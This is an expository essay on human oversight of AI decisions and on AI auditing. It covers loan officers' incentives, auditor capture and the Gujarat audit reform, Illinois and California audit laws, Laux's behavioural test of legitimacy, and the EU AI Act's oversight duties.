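The bank could separate these causes by randomly giving some officers a larger bonus for confirmed catches, others a smaller quota, and others training in how to recognise the system's errors. A higher catch rate with the bonus would suggest that officers had lacked effort. A higher rate with the smaller quota would suggest that they had lacked time, and a higher rate with the training would suggest that they had lacked ability. The bank would also need to track false overrides.

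It should also test the changes together. Suppose an officer is willing to check 40% of her files carefully without a bonus, and all of them with one. The other figures are the same as in the earlier example of daily quotas.

| Files per day | Catch rate without the bonus | Catch rate with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 280 | 31% | 31% |
| 140 | 32% | 71% |

With 280 files, the bonus has no effect because she has no time to earn it. Halving the quota alone has almost no effect because she does not want to spend the extra time checking. A bank that tried each change separately would wrongly conclude that neither effort nor time was the problem.

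The content of the training also matters. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The trial had no group of untrained doctors, so it cannot show whether the training reduced the harm. The bank would need to leave some officers untrained to find out.

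If trained officers with a bonus and plenty of time still miss most errors, the bank could give some of them the same files without the recommendation. If they decide correctly, the recommendation has been misleading them, and the bank should record their judgement before showing it to them. If they still decide wrongly, the files may not contain the information they need, in which case the bank will have to get it from the applicant.

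## Auditors and the people who appoint them

The bank can find out what is holding its officers back only if somebody tests them and reports the result honestly. An auditor often does this job, as a second-degree overseer whose incentives differ from the officers'. The bank has at least one reason to want an officer to be careful, because it loses money when she approves a bad loan. But when the auditor finds a fault, the bank may have to retrain its system, reopen refused applications or explain itself to a regulator. If the bank also chooses and pays the auditor, his next contract depends on a client that may prefer him to find nothing.

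### What a favourable report is worth to the auditor

Suppose a bank's auditor makes a profit of £20,000 a year from the audit. The bank is 90% likely to hire him again after a favourable report and 50% likely after a critical one, so a critical report costs him an average of £8,000 in profit the next year. If he hides a serious fault and someone discovers it, he loses £200,000 of other business.

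| Who chooses next year's auditor | Chance that someone discovers the hidden fault | Average gain from hiding it | Average loss from hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank | 2% | £8,000 | £4,000 |
| The bank | 5% | £8,000 | £10,000 |
| A regulator, by lot | 2% | £0 | £4,000 |

An auditor who cares only about money hides the fault in the first case and reports it in the other two. A regulator could therefore get him to report it by checking his work more often or by no longer letting the bank appoint him. The example understates his incentive to hide the fault, because an auditor who agrees on the conclusion with the bank in advance can also skip the work, and a reputation for leniency may bring him other clients.

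Laux calls this problem capture and thinks AI auditors are at particular risk because a few very large companies lead the industry. There is some evidence of capture in finance. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies' credit, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

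Auditors can be captured without deliberately lying. Max Bazerman and colleagues argue that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If this fully explained capture, changing auditors' incentives might achieve little.

### Rotation, panels, competition and appeals

Laux would design oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or self-interested, an approach he calls institutionalised distrust. Several of his proposals apply to auditors, and each has a drawback.

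Rotation limits how long an auditor can work for the same client. In his last permitted year he has no contract to protect, but his successor then has to learn the system from the beginning. Suppose an auditor finds 60% of a system's faults in his first year and 80% in later years. Changing auditors every year keeps the rate at 60%, while a three-year limit gives an average of 73%. An honest permanent auditor would be best for the bank, but one who hid half of what he found in order to stay would report only 40%, which is worse than yearly rotation. Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of competence.

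Collective decisions make it harder for one compromised person to determine the result, which is part of the reasoning behind juries. If each of three auditors independently has a 10% chance of softening his findings, the chance that at least two do so is 2.8%. A bank that hires all three pays three fees for this protection, but gets little of it if they all want to be hired again.

A panel of auditors does not necessarily find more faults than a single auditor. If each of three members has a 70% chance of recognising a particular bias, a majority will recognise it 78% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, a majority will recognise it only 35% of the time. Members can also copy one another's mistakes. The EU's AI Act requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications, which Laux considers almost always too few to improve judgement, though it may guard against bad motives.

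Laux also wants to limit the power of any one oversight body by having several of similar technical ability, and suggests that competition between them could work well. He gives the example of Airbus and Boeing, which developed rival approaches to automation in aviation. The drawback is that a regulator may have to move decisions from its most capable body to a weaker one. The effect of competition also depends heavily on who the customer is. Auditors who compete for a regulator's approval have a reason to be accurate, while those who compete for the bank's business may have a reason to be cheap and lenient.

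Appeals let people challenge an auditor's decision, but they take time and work only if the people affected know enough to object. The bank will appeal against a harsh report but has no reason to appeal against one that is too lenient. The applicants harmed by the fault the auditor left out may never learn that there was an audit. Laux therefore links appeals to transparency, and suggests considering legal liability for overseers who fail intentionally or through negligence.

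### How Gujarat's factories bought their audits

The best evidence on changing an auditor's incentives comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator.

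The scheme's rules already included safeguards. Auditors worked in teams of four with set qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports.

Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in their study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, and auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could be bought for as little as 10,000 rupees. At those prices, some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

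The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 under the usual system and randomly chose 233 for a reformed one, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use him.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
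- Engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

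The colleges were not certified to audit factories of this kind, so they were not competing with the auditors they checked. The accuracy score averaged positive and negative differences, so an auditor who reported one pollutant too high and another too low could still score well.

### More honest reports and less pollution

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the usual system, without warning the auditors. The table compares the two systems in that season. "Just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

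| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of auditors' over colleges' readings within the limit, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

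Under the usual system, auditors reported only 7% of dust readings as above the limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the colleges found. This suggests that many auditors wrote down a number within the limit without measuring, since an auditor who only wanted to make a clean factory look good would have reported its true figure.

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about four fifths. Nine auditing firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once, so each firm's reports can be compared across the two. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a reformed factory than at an ordinary one. Lack of skill cannot easily explain this, because a firm that can measure pollution properly at one factory can presumably do so at another. The result also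 counts against the idea that no incentives can make auditors impartial.

The comparison within firms is less certain after adjusting for real differences in pollution, as measured by the colleges. With that adjustment, the reform reduced understatement by an estimated 0.15 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.10.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution themselves. Average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the reformed audit system than at those under the usual one. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the small fall in air pollution could have been due to chance. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the usual system, and capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping the readings because those factories had long records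 of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. The improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters, probably because of how the regulator used its powers. It issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit, so a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

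The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300, but they warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions. Two years may also be too short to see how auditors and factories would adapt. For example, the colleges might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

### Why the parts cannot be separated

Every reformed factory got random assignment, central payment, higher fees and repeat measurements together, so the experiment measured only their combined effect.

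Duflo and colleagues expected the parts to depend on one another. An auditor who was paid more but never checked could keep the money or share it with the factory. Repeat measurements would have less effect if factories could still reward leniency with another contract. Assigning auditors at random would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

Accuracy pay began a year after the other reforms, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at the reformed factories had been falling during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other factories when the new pay began. But all the reformed factories started the new pay at the same time, so something else that changed then could explain the jump. The researchers had also just used the first year's readings to show auditors how the score worked, and some auditors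 may have improved because they had learned how inaccurate their readings were.

There is weaker evidence that the repeat measurements mattered too. Under the usual system, auditing firms reported more accurately on a factory if the colleges had recently checked another of their clients under that system, probably because the firms had realised that someone might check them at any factory.

### What AI audits would need

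The Gujarat auditors mostly knew how to do their job but had reasons not to do it. An AI auditor, however, may be willing to report a dangerous flaw but unable to find it. In that case, neither assigning auditors to companies at random nor paying them for accuracy would by itself give them the skills they lack.

A second team must be able to repeat an auditor's work. Two laboratories using the same method should get similar figures for the same waste water, and two teams could run the same test on the same version of an AI model if the company kept that version available. But the teams may reasonably disagree about whether a company's managers have enough authority over safety. A bonus for agreeing with the second team might then encourage auditors to guess its opinion.

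Random assignment requires enough qualified auditors with no ties to the companies. Gujarat had 42 auditing firms active in the study's first year, and the reformed scheme attracted more interest than it could use. If only three firms can audit the most advanced AI models, and each already works for one of the developers, a regulator would have little choice in assigning them. Auditing an AI model may also be harder to hand over to a new auditor than taking pollution readings. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where an auditor has to invest heavily in learning a client's affairs, a regulator could assign the same auditor for several years at a time.

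Auditors need to be able to see what they are auditing. Factories in Gujarat knew when auditors were coming and could run their pollution filters that day, but they could not hide the chimney. An AI company could hide more, because it controls the models, the records and the computers the auditors use. Honest reports changed what the Gujarat factories did because a regulator punished the worst offenders. An accurate AI audit that nobody acts on would inform the public, but it would not give the company the same reason to change.

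### Illinois lets developers choose their auditors

Illinois will require audits of the companies that build the most powerful AI models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models exceed a threshold of computing power. From 1 January 2028, each must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's requirements on managing catastrophic risks. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the similar laws in California and New York do not require such audits.

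The law deals with the crudest conflicts of interest. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the audit's results. The auditor must have relevant expertise, disclose conflicts of interest and sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state.

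But the developer still selects and pays the auditor. The Act has no rules on rotating auditors, dismissing them or having the state approve them.

| | Gujarat, usual system | Gujarat, reformed system | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The factory | A central pool | The developer |
| Can the client replace him after a critical report? | Yes | No | The Act does not prevent it |
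| Longest run with one client | Three years | A new draw each year | No limit |
| Who repeats his work | Nobody routinely | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | The Act requires nobody to |

On these points, Illinois's arrangement resembles the system that failed in Gujarat, but it lacks Gujarat's three-year limit. The ban on result-based pay covers the current year's fee but does not expressly stop a developer from hiring a more lenient auditor the next year. The Act also does not say whether an auditor's hope of another contract counts as a financial interest. A developer might also drop an auditor whose draft looked unfavourable, because the developer's duty to publish begins only when it receives the report.

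Developers have some reason to want a lenient auditor. A developer that breaks its own published safety framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and an honest audit could supply the evidence. Because $1 million is less than 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, bad publicity may worry developers more than the fine. The Act penalizes developers for failures connected with the audit but sets no penalty for an auditor who files a false report, although the auditor might face consequences under other laws.

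Illinois's audits may be more reliable than Gujarat's, because the public will be able to read at least part of each report and a well-known auditing firm may value its reputation more than any single client's business. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in markets with few auditors, but add that recent American experience suggests it is not enough without regulation.

Illinois could adopt much of the Gujarat reform without paying for the audits itself. The General Assembly has already told the state's emergency management agency to charge large developers fees that cover the cost of administering the Act. An amendment could add audit costs to those fees, let the agency assign the auditors, and have a second firm repeat some of their tests.

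### California's registry of auditors

California has begun by regulating auditors, through two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). Under AB 1405, from 2029 only auditors registered with the state may sell or conduct audits of whether an AI system's controls meet California law. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of state-recognised "independent verification organizations". Newsom has since ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year.

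Registered auditors may not take work in which a financial or other interest could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and may not review their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the client within the previous 12 months. These rules cover past ties well, but the auditor's wish for future work is harder to regulate. Nearly every auditor has it, so treating it as a disqualifying interest would leave few auditors on the registry.

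In CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, says that industry cannot be expected to "grade its own homework". However, neither law obliges a company to have an audit, and Mondaq describes no rule that stops the client from choosing, paying or dismissing its auditor. Mondaq also says that an audit can help reduce a company's legal liability for harm caused by AI, which gives the company a reason to buy one and to hope for a favourable result.

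A separate law, SB 1119, requires companies that run companion chatbots to obtain independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Such requirements increase demand for auditors, so it matters more whether auditors compete on accuracy or on pleasing the companies that hire them.

### External auditors and embedded evaluators by agreement

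On 29 September 2026, technology executives signed an accord with President Donald Trump. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* describes it as a voluntary agreement to "self-police" AI development. Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. "External" means only that the auditor works outside the company. The Gujarat auditors were external too, and their independence depended on who appointed them. Because the accord is voluntary, a company can also leave it, which gives the company leverage over even an auditor it did not choose.

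ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* that Anthropic had committed to embedded third-party evaluators and that OpenAI had pledged to do the same. California's governor is considering a similar plan to place verification organizations inside the leading AI companies.

An evaluator embedded in a company could see much more than an auditor who visits once a year. She might watch a test as it happens, ask the engineers about a strange result and notice when a plan changes. The company would also find it harder to make its work look better before she saw it.

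But she may depend more on the company. An auditor whose ten clients pay him equally loses a tenth of his income if one drops him over a critical report, while an evaluator placed with a single developer could lose all of hers. She will also see the same colleagues every day, and may come to share their view of which risks are acceptable. Bazerman's warning about involvement in a client's interests applies more to her than to a visitor.

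A promise to embed an evaluator leaves open who selects her, pays her and can remove her. If the developer controls all three, she has better access than an auditor but stronger versions of the same incentives. If an outside body appoints her for a fixed term, pays her from a common fund and must approve her removal, she can report a fault without risking her job. A second evaluator should still repeat a random sample of her tests, since the Gujarat auditors became more honest under a reform that included such checks. The developer would also have to keep each model version she tested so that the second evaluator could repeat the test on it.

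## The behavioural test of legitimacy

An evaluator can do her job badly even if an outside body appoints, pays and protects her. Her independence removes some reasons to fail, but it is not evidence that she finds the faults. Laux thinks institutions that rely on overseers should have such evidence and publish it. His argument grew out of earlier work on the judges of the EU's Court of Justice, who are far more independent than a loan officer.

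### Three dimensions of legitimacy

In *Public Epistemic Authority*, a book about the court, Laux (2022) distinguishes three dimensions of an authority's legitimacy. In the moral dimension, a legitimate authority has a right to rule, which may include a right to coerce people and an obligation on them to obey. In the factual dimension, an authority is legitimate if the public believes it is. In the institutional dimension, its legitimacy depends on having the professional competence for the function people have assigned to it.

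Suppose the bank in the earlier examples belongs to the state and lends public money.

| Dimension | Question about the bank | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Does it have the right to decide who gets public loans? | The law that created it, and moral argument about that law |
| Factual | Do citizens accept its authority? | Surveys and complaints |
| Institutional | Is it competent at deciding applications? | How good its decisions are |

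The answers can differ, since citizens' trust in a bank may not match how well it decides. The dimensions are also connected, because competence matters only if there is a moral reason to want correct decisions.

In the paper *Public Epistemic Authority*, Laux (2019) says that scholars of international courts had mostly studied the moral and factual dimensions of legitimacy. He finds it odd that they paid less attention to how well judges do their job. Voters do not choose international judges, yet these judges can limit what parliaments do. They owe their position to their legal expertise, so it is fair to ask whether they are good at the task. Laux points out that an umpire could also settle disputes by tossing a coin, so people must expect more from a court than a settlement.

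### The conceptual, comparative and behavioural tests

The book applies three tests to the EU court. The chapter on the court's role applies the conceptual test and starts by classifying the court's jurisdiction. An institution's function has to be clear before anyone can assess its competence. Laux describes the function of international courts as reliably determining whether someone has breached the law.

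The comparative test compares how likely different institutions, or different designs of one institution, are to reach the right answer. It relies on mathematical models rather than observation. One is the Condorcet jury theorem, which applies to majority votes between two options when one is correct. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and they judge independently, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one.

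The behavioural test screens for biases in people's reasoning or motives, and for other distortions. It complements the comparative test because shared biases remove the independence that the theorem requires. The table shows how likely a majority is to be right in three sizes of panel that the EU court uses, if each judge is right 70% of the time.

| Judges | Each judges independently | All follow one colleague |
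|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 70% |
| 15 | 95% | 70% |

Outside experts can have the same influence as that colleague. When Laux was writing, the EU court had followed the advice of every expert it had appointed. An AI system's recommendation could influence the bank's officers in the same way. If three of them review a file and all defer to the recommendation, the panel is as accurate as the system. The comparative test would still favour the panel over a single officer, and the bank would discover its mistake only by studying how the officers behave.

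### Applying the behavioural test to judges

The book's chapter on the behavioural test covers general theories of judgement and decision-making, and then theories of judicial behaviour. Laux gives motivated cognition as an example of what can go wrong. A judge who prefers one outcome may reason towards it without being fully aware of it, even if she knows the law very well.

Laux illustrates the test with legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang's 2016 study of the EU court, but does not present it as a complete application of the test. Zhang found that more than 65% of the judges had worked in government before joining the court. The judges deliberate in secret, so a government cannot monitor how its nominee votes. She argues that governments therefore choose people they expect to act in their interest.

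Zhang also studied pay. The judges earn far more than most national supreme court judges, which may attract better candidates but also people who care more about the benefits than about judging. The court issues a single judgment without dissents, which she thinks encourages judges to free-ride on their colleagues' work.

According to Zhang's interviews, less capable judges depend more on their legal secretaries, who can end up making the real decisions. Of the secretaries whose careers she traced on LinkedIn, about 80% had studied law in France, Belgium or Luxembourg. The legal thinking at a court with judges from every member state may therefore be less diverse than its membership suggests. But her sample included only a quarter of the secretaries at the Court of Justice and just under half of those at the lower General Court, and LinkedIn probably under-represents people who stay in public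 service. The study gives reasons to suspect distortions but does not measure how many judgments they changed.

The formal selection process reveals little about behaviour in office. A panel of jurists advises governments on candidates' legal ability, experience, languages and independence. Between 2010 and early 2018, it gave unfavourable opinions on 14 of 73 people seeking a first term and on none of the 74 seeking another. These figures don't show whether all 74 had performed well or the panel was reluctant to reject a sitting judge.

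The book calls one obstacle the "black box problem". Laux describes the EU court as largely a black box because it deliberates in secret and does not publish dissents. In 2007, for example, a panel of 13 judges of what is now the General Court upheld a decision that Microsoft had broken competition law. Bo Vesterdorf, who had presided over the case, later gave a lecture criticising part of the court's reasoning. Outsiders could infer that the judges had disagreed, but not whether the split was 12 to 1 or 7 to 6.

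Laux ends the chapter's discussion of the test with the "grave mistakes approach". Grave mistakes are useful evidence about any hidden decision process because observers can often recognise them without knowing how the decision-maker reasoned. For example, if a loan officer refuses an applicant because the AI system confused the applicant with somebody else, observers can see that the review failed without having a theory of fair lending.

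Overseers are in some ways easier to test than judges. The bank can put a fictitious case with a known answer in an officer's queue, which nobody can do with a court's docket. It can also record whether she opened the file. But the bank owns this evidence, so outsiders can see it only if the bank lets them.

### The principle of justification

In 2023, Laux applied these ideas to AI oversight. His proposals for institutionalised distrust include the rotation and appeals discussed above, but they begin with a principle of justification. Public authority is legitimate only if it is justified, and part of the justification is that officials can do the work people expect of them. An incompetent overseer therefore weakens the institution's legitimacy. The wrong incentives can also make an overseer perform worse, so the principle applies to motivation as well as competence.

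In this context, Laux wrote that more research was needed on how external incentives and intrinsic motivation affect overseers. He concluded that institutions should test the behavioural factors of oversight empirically, and referred readers to the behavioural test in his book.

Ben Green had already proposed that government agencies write a report justifying any algorithm they want to use. The report would have to include evidence that the planned human oversight works, and an agency without such evidence would have to run experiments. Laux largely agrees, and his attention to incentives adds an important requirement. The evidence would have to come from conditions close to those of the real job, because an officer who catches errors in a quiet experiment may approve files unread when she has a quota to meet.

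The EU's AI Act says that overseers must have the necessary competence, training and authority. Laux, writing about the draft, thought it would go too far to interpret it as requiring tests of whether their oversight is effective. An institution could therefore comply with the Act as he read it and still fail his principle. He wanted technical standards to require disclosure of how overseers perform.

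Laux developed his principles mainly for public institutions but suggests that they may also be relevant to private ones. He cites Reuben Binns's argument that companies too should justify automated decisions to the people affected. A private bank asks applicants to accept its decisions even though it claims no right to rule, and it may give an officer's review as a reason to accept them.

### The argument in four steps

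Laux does not set out his reasoning as a formal argument, but it can be reconstructed like this:

1. An institution's authority rests partly on its competence at its assigned function.
2. Its competence depends on how its officials behave in the real conditions of the job, including their incentives.
3. How overseers of AI behave in those conditions is uncertain.
4. An institution that relies on overseers to justify its use of AI therefore needs evidence of how they behave.

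Laux rejects the view that authority comes entirely from a fair procedure, which contradicts the opening step. On that view, if parliament passes a law that gives a loan officer the final decision, she has the authority to make it, however badly she decides. Laux objects that this offers little protection against terrible results and could legitimise witch trials. He also rejects the opposite view, that good results are enough, because it ignores how deeply people disagree about values.

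He prefers the philosopher David Estlund's epistemic proceduralism, under which a legitimate form of government has to be acceptable to all reasonable points of view, more likely than chance to choose just policies, and better at this than the alternatives. Beating chance would be far too low a standard for an overseer. When a system rarely errs, an officer can be much better than chance at spotting its errors and still overturn more correct decisions than wrong ones. Her review has to do better than the alternatives, including the AI system alone.

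In the Gujarat experiment, the same auditing firms reported more honestly under better incentives, which supports the link between competence and behaviour. Some professionals may work equally well under almost any incentives, but an institution that relies on this should be able to show it from their behaviour.

Whether overseers' behaviour is uncertain depends on the job. Green reviewed the research and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what oversight policies expect of them. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, is slightly more hopeful. It mentions promising cases but says that people working with AI rarely do better than the AI alone. Anyone who is convinced by Green's conclusion should reject the claim of uncertainty, but that makes the institution's position worse, because it would have to explain why its own overseers are an exception. By contrast,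 a hospital with years of reliable records on its radiologists may already have the evidence it needs, at least until it changes the AI system or the workload.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the institution must prove its overseers are effective. Uncertainty alone does not show that the burden of proof falls on the institution rather than on its critics. Courts, for example, operate without psychologists first testing their judges.

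A case that Laux discusses for another purpose suggests how to divide the burden. In 2009, the EU limited the use of MMT, a metallic petrol additive suspected of harming health and damaging vehicles. Its producer, Afton Chemical, objected that there was too little evidence of harm. Studies by carmakers and MMT producers had reached very different conclusions, and no clear test method existed. The EU court upheld the limits because the legislature had serious grounds for doubt and the limits were provisional until someone developed a test.

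By analogy, a regulator could let an agency use a high-risk AI system on a small scale while it collects evidence about the system's overseers, and allow wider use only if the overseers perform well. This seems reasonable when an error could cause someone to lose their home or liberty. It is less clearly right when delay is dangerous, as it might be for a medical system that gets patients treated sooner. The case also shows why it matters who produces the evidence, since a company that sells an AI system has an interest in finding that its human reviewers work well.

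### Disagreement about what counts as a good decision

A behavioural test needs a standard of performance. A standard for safety is often easy to set, because almost everyone agrees that deaths and injuries are bad. But people disagree about what makes a lending decision fair, and an officer cannot be scored without an agreed standard.

It is even harder to check whether courts decide correctly. Laux notes that often the only way to find out whether a judgment was right, such as a verdict on a criminal defendant's guilt, is to hold another trial. Other cases are hard because it is unclear what the law requires when rights conflict. Laux cites *Google Spain*, in which a man wanted Google to stop linking his name to a 1998 newspaper notice about the auction of property to recover his debts. The EU court had to weigh his privacy against Google's business interests and the public's interest in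 the information, with an exception for people in public life. It sided with him, but the legal scholar Filippo Fontanelli thinks the opposite result would have been equally plausible. Any test that scored the judges on that case would have to assume that one side was right.

One reply is that many value judgements depend partly on facts, and a test can measure how well people handle the factual part. For example, it can check whether an officer noticed an applicant's second income, even though whether irregular income should count against the applicant is a question of values. Laux calls principles that combine values and facts "fact-sensitive".

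Another reply, from the political theorist Jon Elster, is to design institutions to remove the worst distortions instead of aiming for an ideal outcome. If an officer overrides the system less often at the end of her shift, or treats identical applicants differently because of their names, something has gone wrong on almost any view of fairness. Laux thinks institutions can aim higher for courts by using the models of collective judgement as a benchmark.

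These replies defend much of the test, but not all of it. A careful, consistent officer may still apply an unfair lending policy, and a high score could make the policy look fairer than it is. Laux warns that written justifications can create an illusion of certainty about values. The bank should therefore publish its standard along with the score, so that people who reject the standard know how much weight to give the result.

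### Reasons for having a person that have nothing to do with accuracy

People may want a human decision even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Human involvement may show respect for the applicant's dignity, let him plead his case, or give him someone to hold responsible. If these are good reasons, an officer who misses many errors could still be worth having.

In-Mind describes an imaginary medical AI system that is right in 90% of cases, working with doctors who are right in 80%, and asks how often the doctors could tell its good outputs from its bad ones. If each case has a yes-or-no answer and the system's errors are independent of the doctor's, the two will disagree in 26% of cases, and the system will be right in 69% of those. If the doctor always follows her own judgement, accuracy falls from the system's 90% to her 80%. A hospital that wants her to have the final say for the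 sake of dignity would have to justify that loss of accuracy.

Several of these other benefits also depend on what the person does. An applicant gains little from pleading with an officer who cannot change the decision, or from asking for reasons the officer doesn't know. The bank could test how often the officer considers new information and whether her explanations are true. These tests don't measure her catch rate, and she might pass one and fail another.

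Some people may value a human decision for its own sake, whatever the human does. The behavioural test has no bearing on that view, but it does affect what the bank can claim. If the officer is there because citizens are entitled to a human decision, the bank should give that as its reason, instead of telling them that she protects them from the system's errors. Laux sees human control of technology as the essence of oversight. He wants to improve overseers' performance, and says his principles are not an argument for removing overseers.

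### Testing the testers

If overseers need testing because they may be incompetent or badly motivated, then the people who test them would need testing for the same reason, and so on without end.

The EU's judicial selection panel shows that the worry is realistic. Some scholars suggest that national judges are more likely to get a favourable opinion than academics or diplomats because the judges' careers resemble those of the panel's members. Armin von Bogdandy and Christoph Krenn argue that the panel cannot avoid making value judgements and has to present them as expertise. Laux adds that if the panel does favour judges, thinking on the court could become less diverse.

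Testers' mistakes can also seriously distort the results. The careful reader of 1,000 loan files caught 15 of the system's 20 errors, or 75%. Suppose her tester recognises all 20 errors but also mistakes 2% of the system's correct recommendations for errors. He will count about 40 errors, and if she rightly accepted the recommendations he misjudged, he will put her catch rate at 38%.

The regress can end because each layer can have a narrower and easier job than the one below. The officer has to judge thousands of unfamiliar files. Her tester has to establish the right answers for only a few hundred, with plenty of time and more information. Someone checking the tester might only have to redo a random sample of those. Eventually, the mistakes another check is likely to prevent would not justify the extra work.

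Laux's proposal for several competing oversight bodies would also let testers check one another, though this won't help if they all share the same blind spot. But without testing, however imperfect, we would have to assume that overseers perform well.

### Trust in a human who changes nothing

Surveys and experiments on public attitudes don't show whether oversight reduces risk, even if they seem to offer an easier way to justify it. According to In-Mind, there is strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI when a human is involved, but limited evidence that the human reduces risk. Its article gives readers a choice between two imaginary hospitals that use the same AI system. One fully automates its treatment plans, and the other has doctors review them. Many people would presumably prefer the second without knowing whether its doctors catch any errors.

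People may have this preference because they expect the doctor to prevent mistakes, consider their individual circumstances or show empathy. They may also think they could persuade her to change a decision, ask her for an explanation or hold her accountable. Or a human presence may just make the system feel familiar, as a picture of a bank card does when someone pays by phone.

Most of these are expectations about what the doctor will do, and they can be wrong. If she approves every plan unread, the patients trust the hospital more but are no safer. In-Mind calls this unwarranted trust. In Laux's terms, the hospital has gained legitimacy in the factual dimension but not in the institutional one. Even a very large increase in trust would therefore not show that the hospital had passed the behavioural test.

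This kind of trust also gives an institution a reason to neglect checking. A reviewer paid £12 an hour who spends three minutes and 20 seconds carefully checking a loan file costs the bank about 67p. One who opens the file and approves the recommendation in 20 seconds costs about 7p. In both cases the bank can tell applicants that a person reviewed the decision. If applicants cannot see the difference, they will not trust the bank any more for spending the extra 60p.

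Applicants could judge a bank's oversight if it published the share of the system's errors that its officers catch, but an honest bank that did this alone might lose applicants. Those who learn that its officers miss a quarter of the errors may prefer a rival that publishes nothing and whose officers miss nearly all of them. The disclosure standards Laux proposes would reduce this disadvantage if they required both banks to report their results in a way that ordinary applicants could understand.

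## How to test whether overseers do their job

Credit applicants can compare how well two banks oversee their AI systems only if both banks have measured their oversight. The EU's AI Act lists what people need to oversee high-risk systems, including credit-scoring systems, but it does not specify what share of a system's errors overseers should catch.

### What the AI Act asks for

Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias.

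Article 26 requires deployers (organisations that use the system, such as the bank) to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*).

Neither article mentions overseers' pay, targets or motives. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for oversight. A bank could therefore train its officers, give them authority to override the AI system, and set a quota of 560 files a day with a bonus for speed. A regulator might argue that an officer with 45 seconds per file lacks the necessary support, but the article does not define support. Hallsworth complains in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* that the Act does not address whether overseers will have the skills, attention or motivation for the job. He is right about motivation, but Article 26 does cover skills.

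Some deployers must also assess how a system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the amended Act, this duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services and certain other deployers, including lenders that score people's creditworthiness. They must describe their oversight measures and notify a regulator of the assessment's results, but a bank, for example, does not have to show that its officers catch the system's errors.

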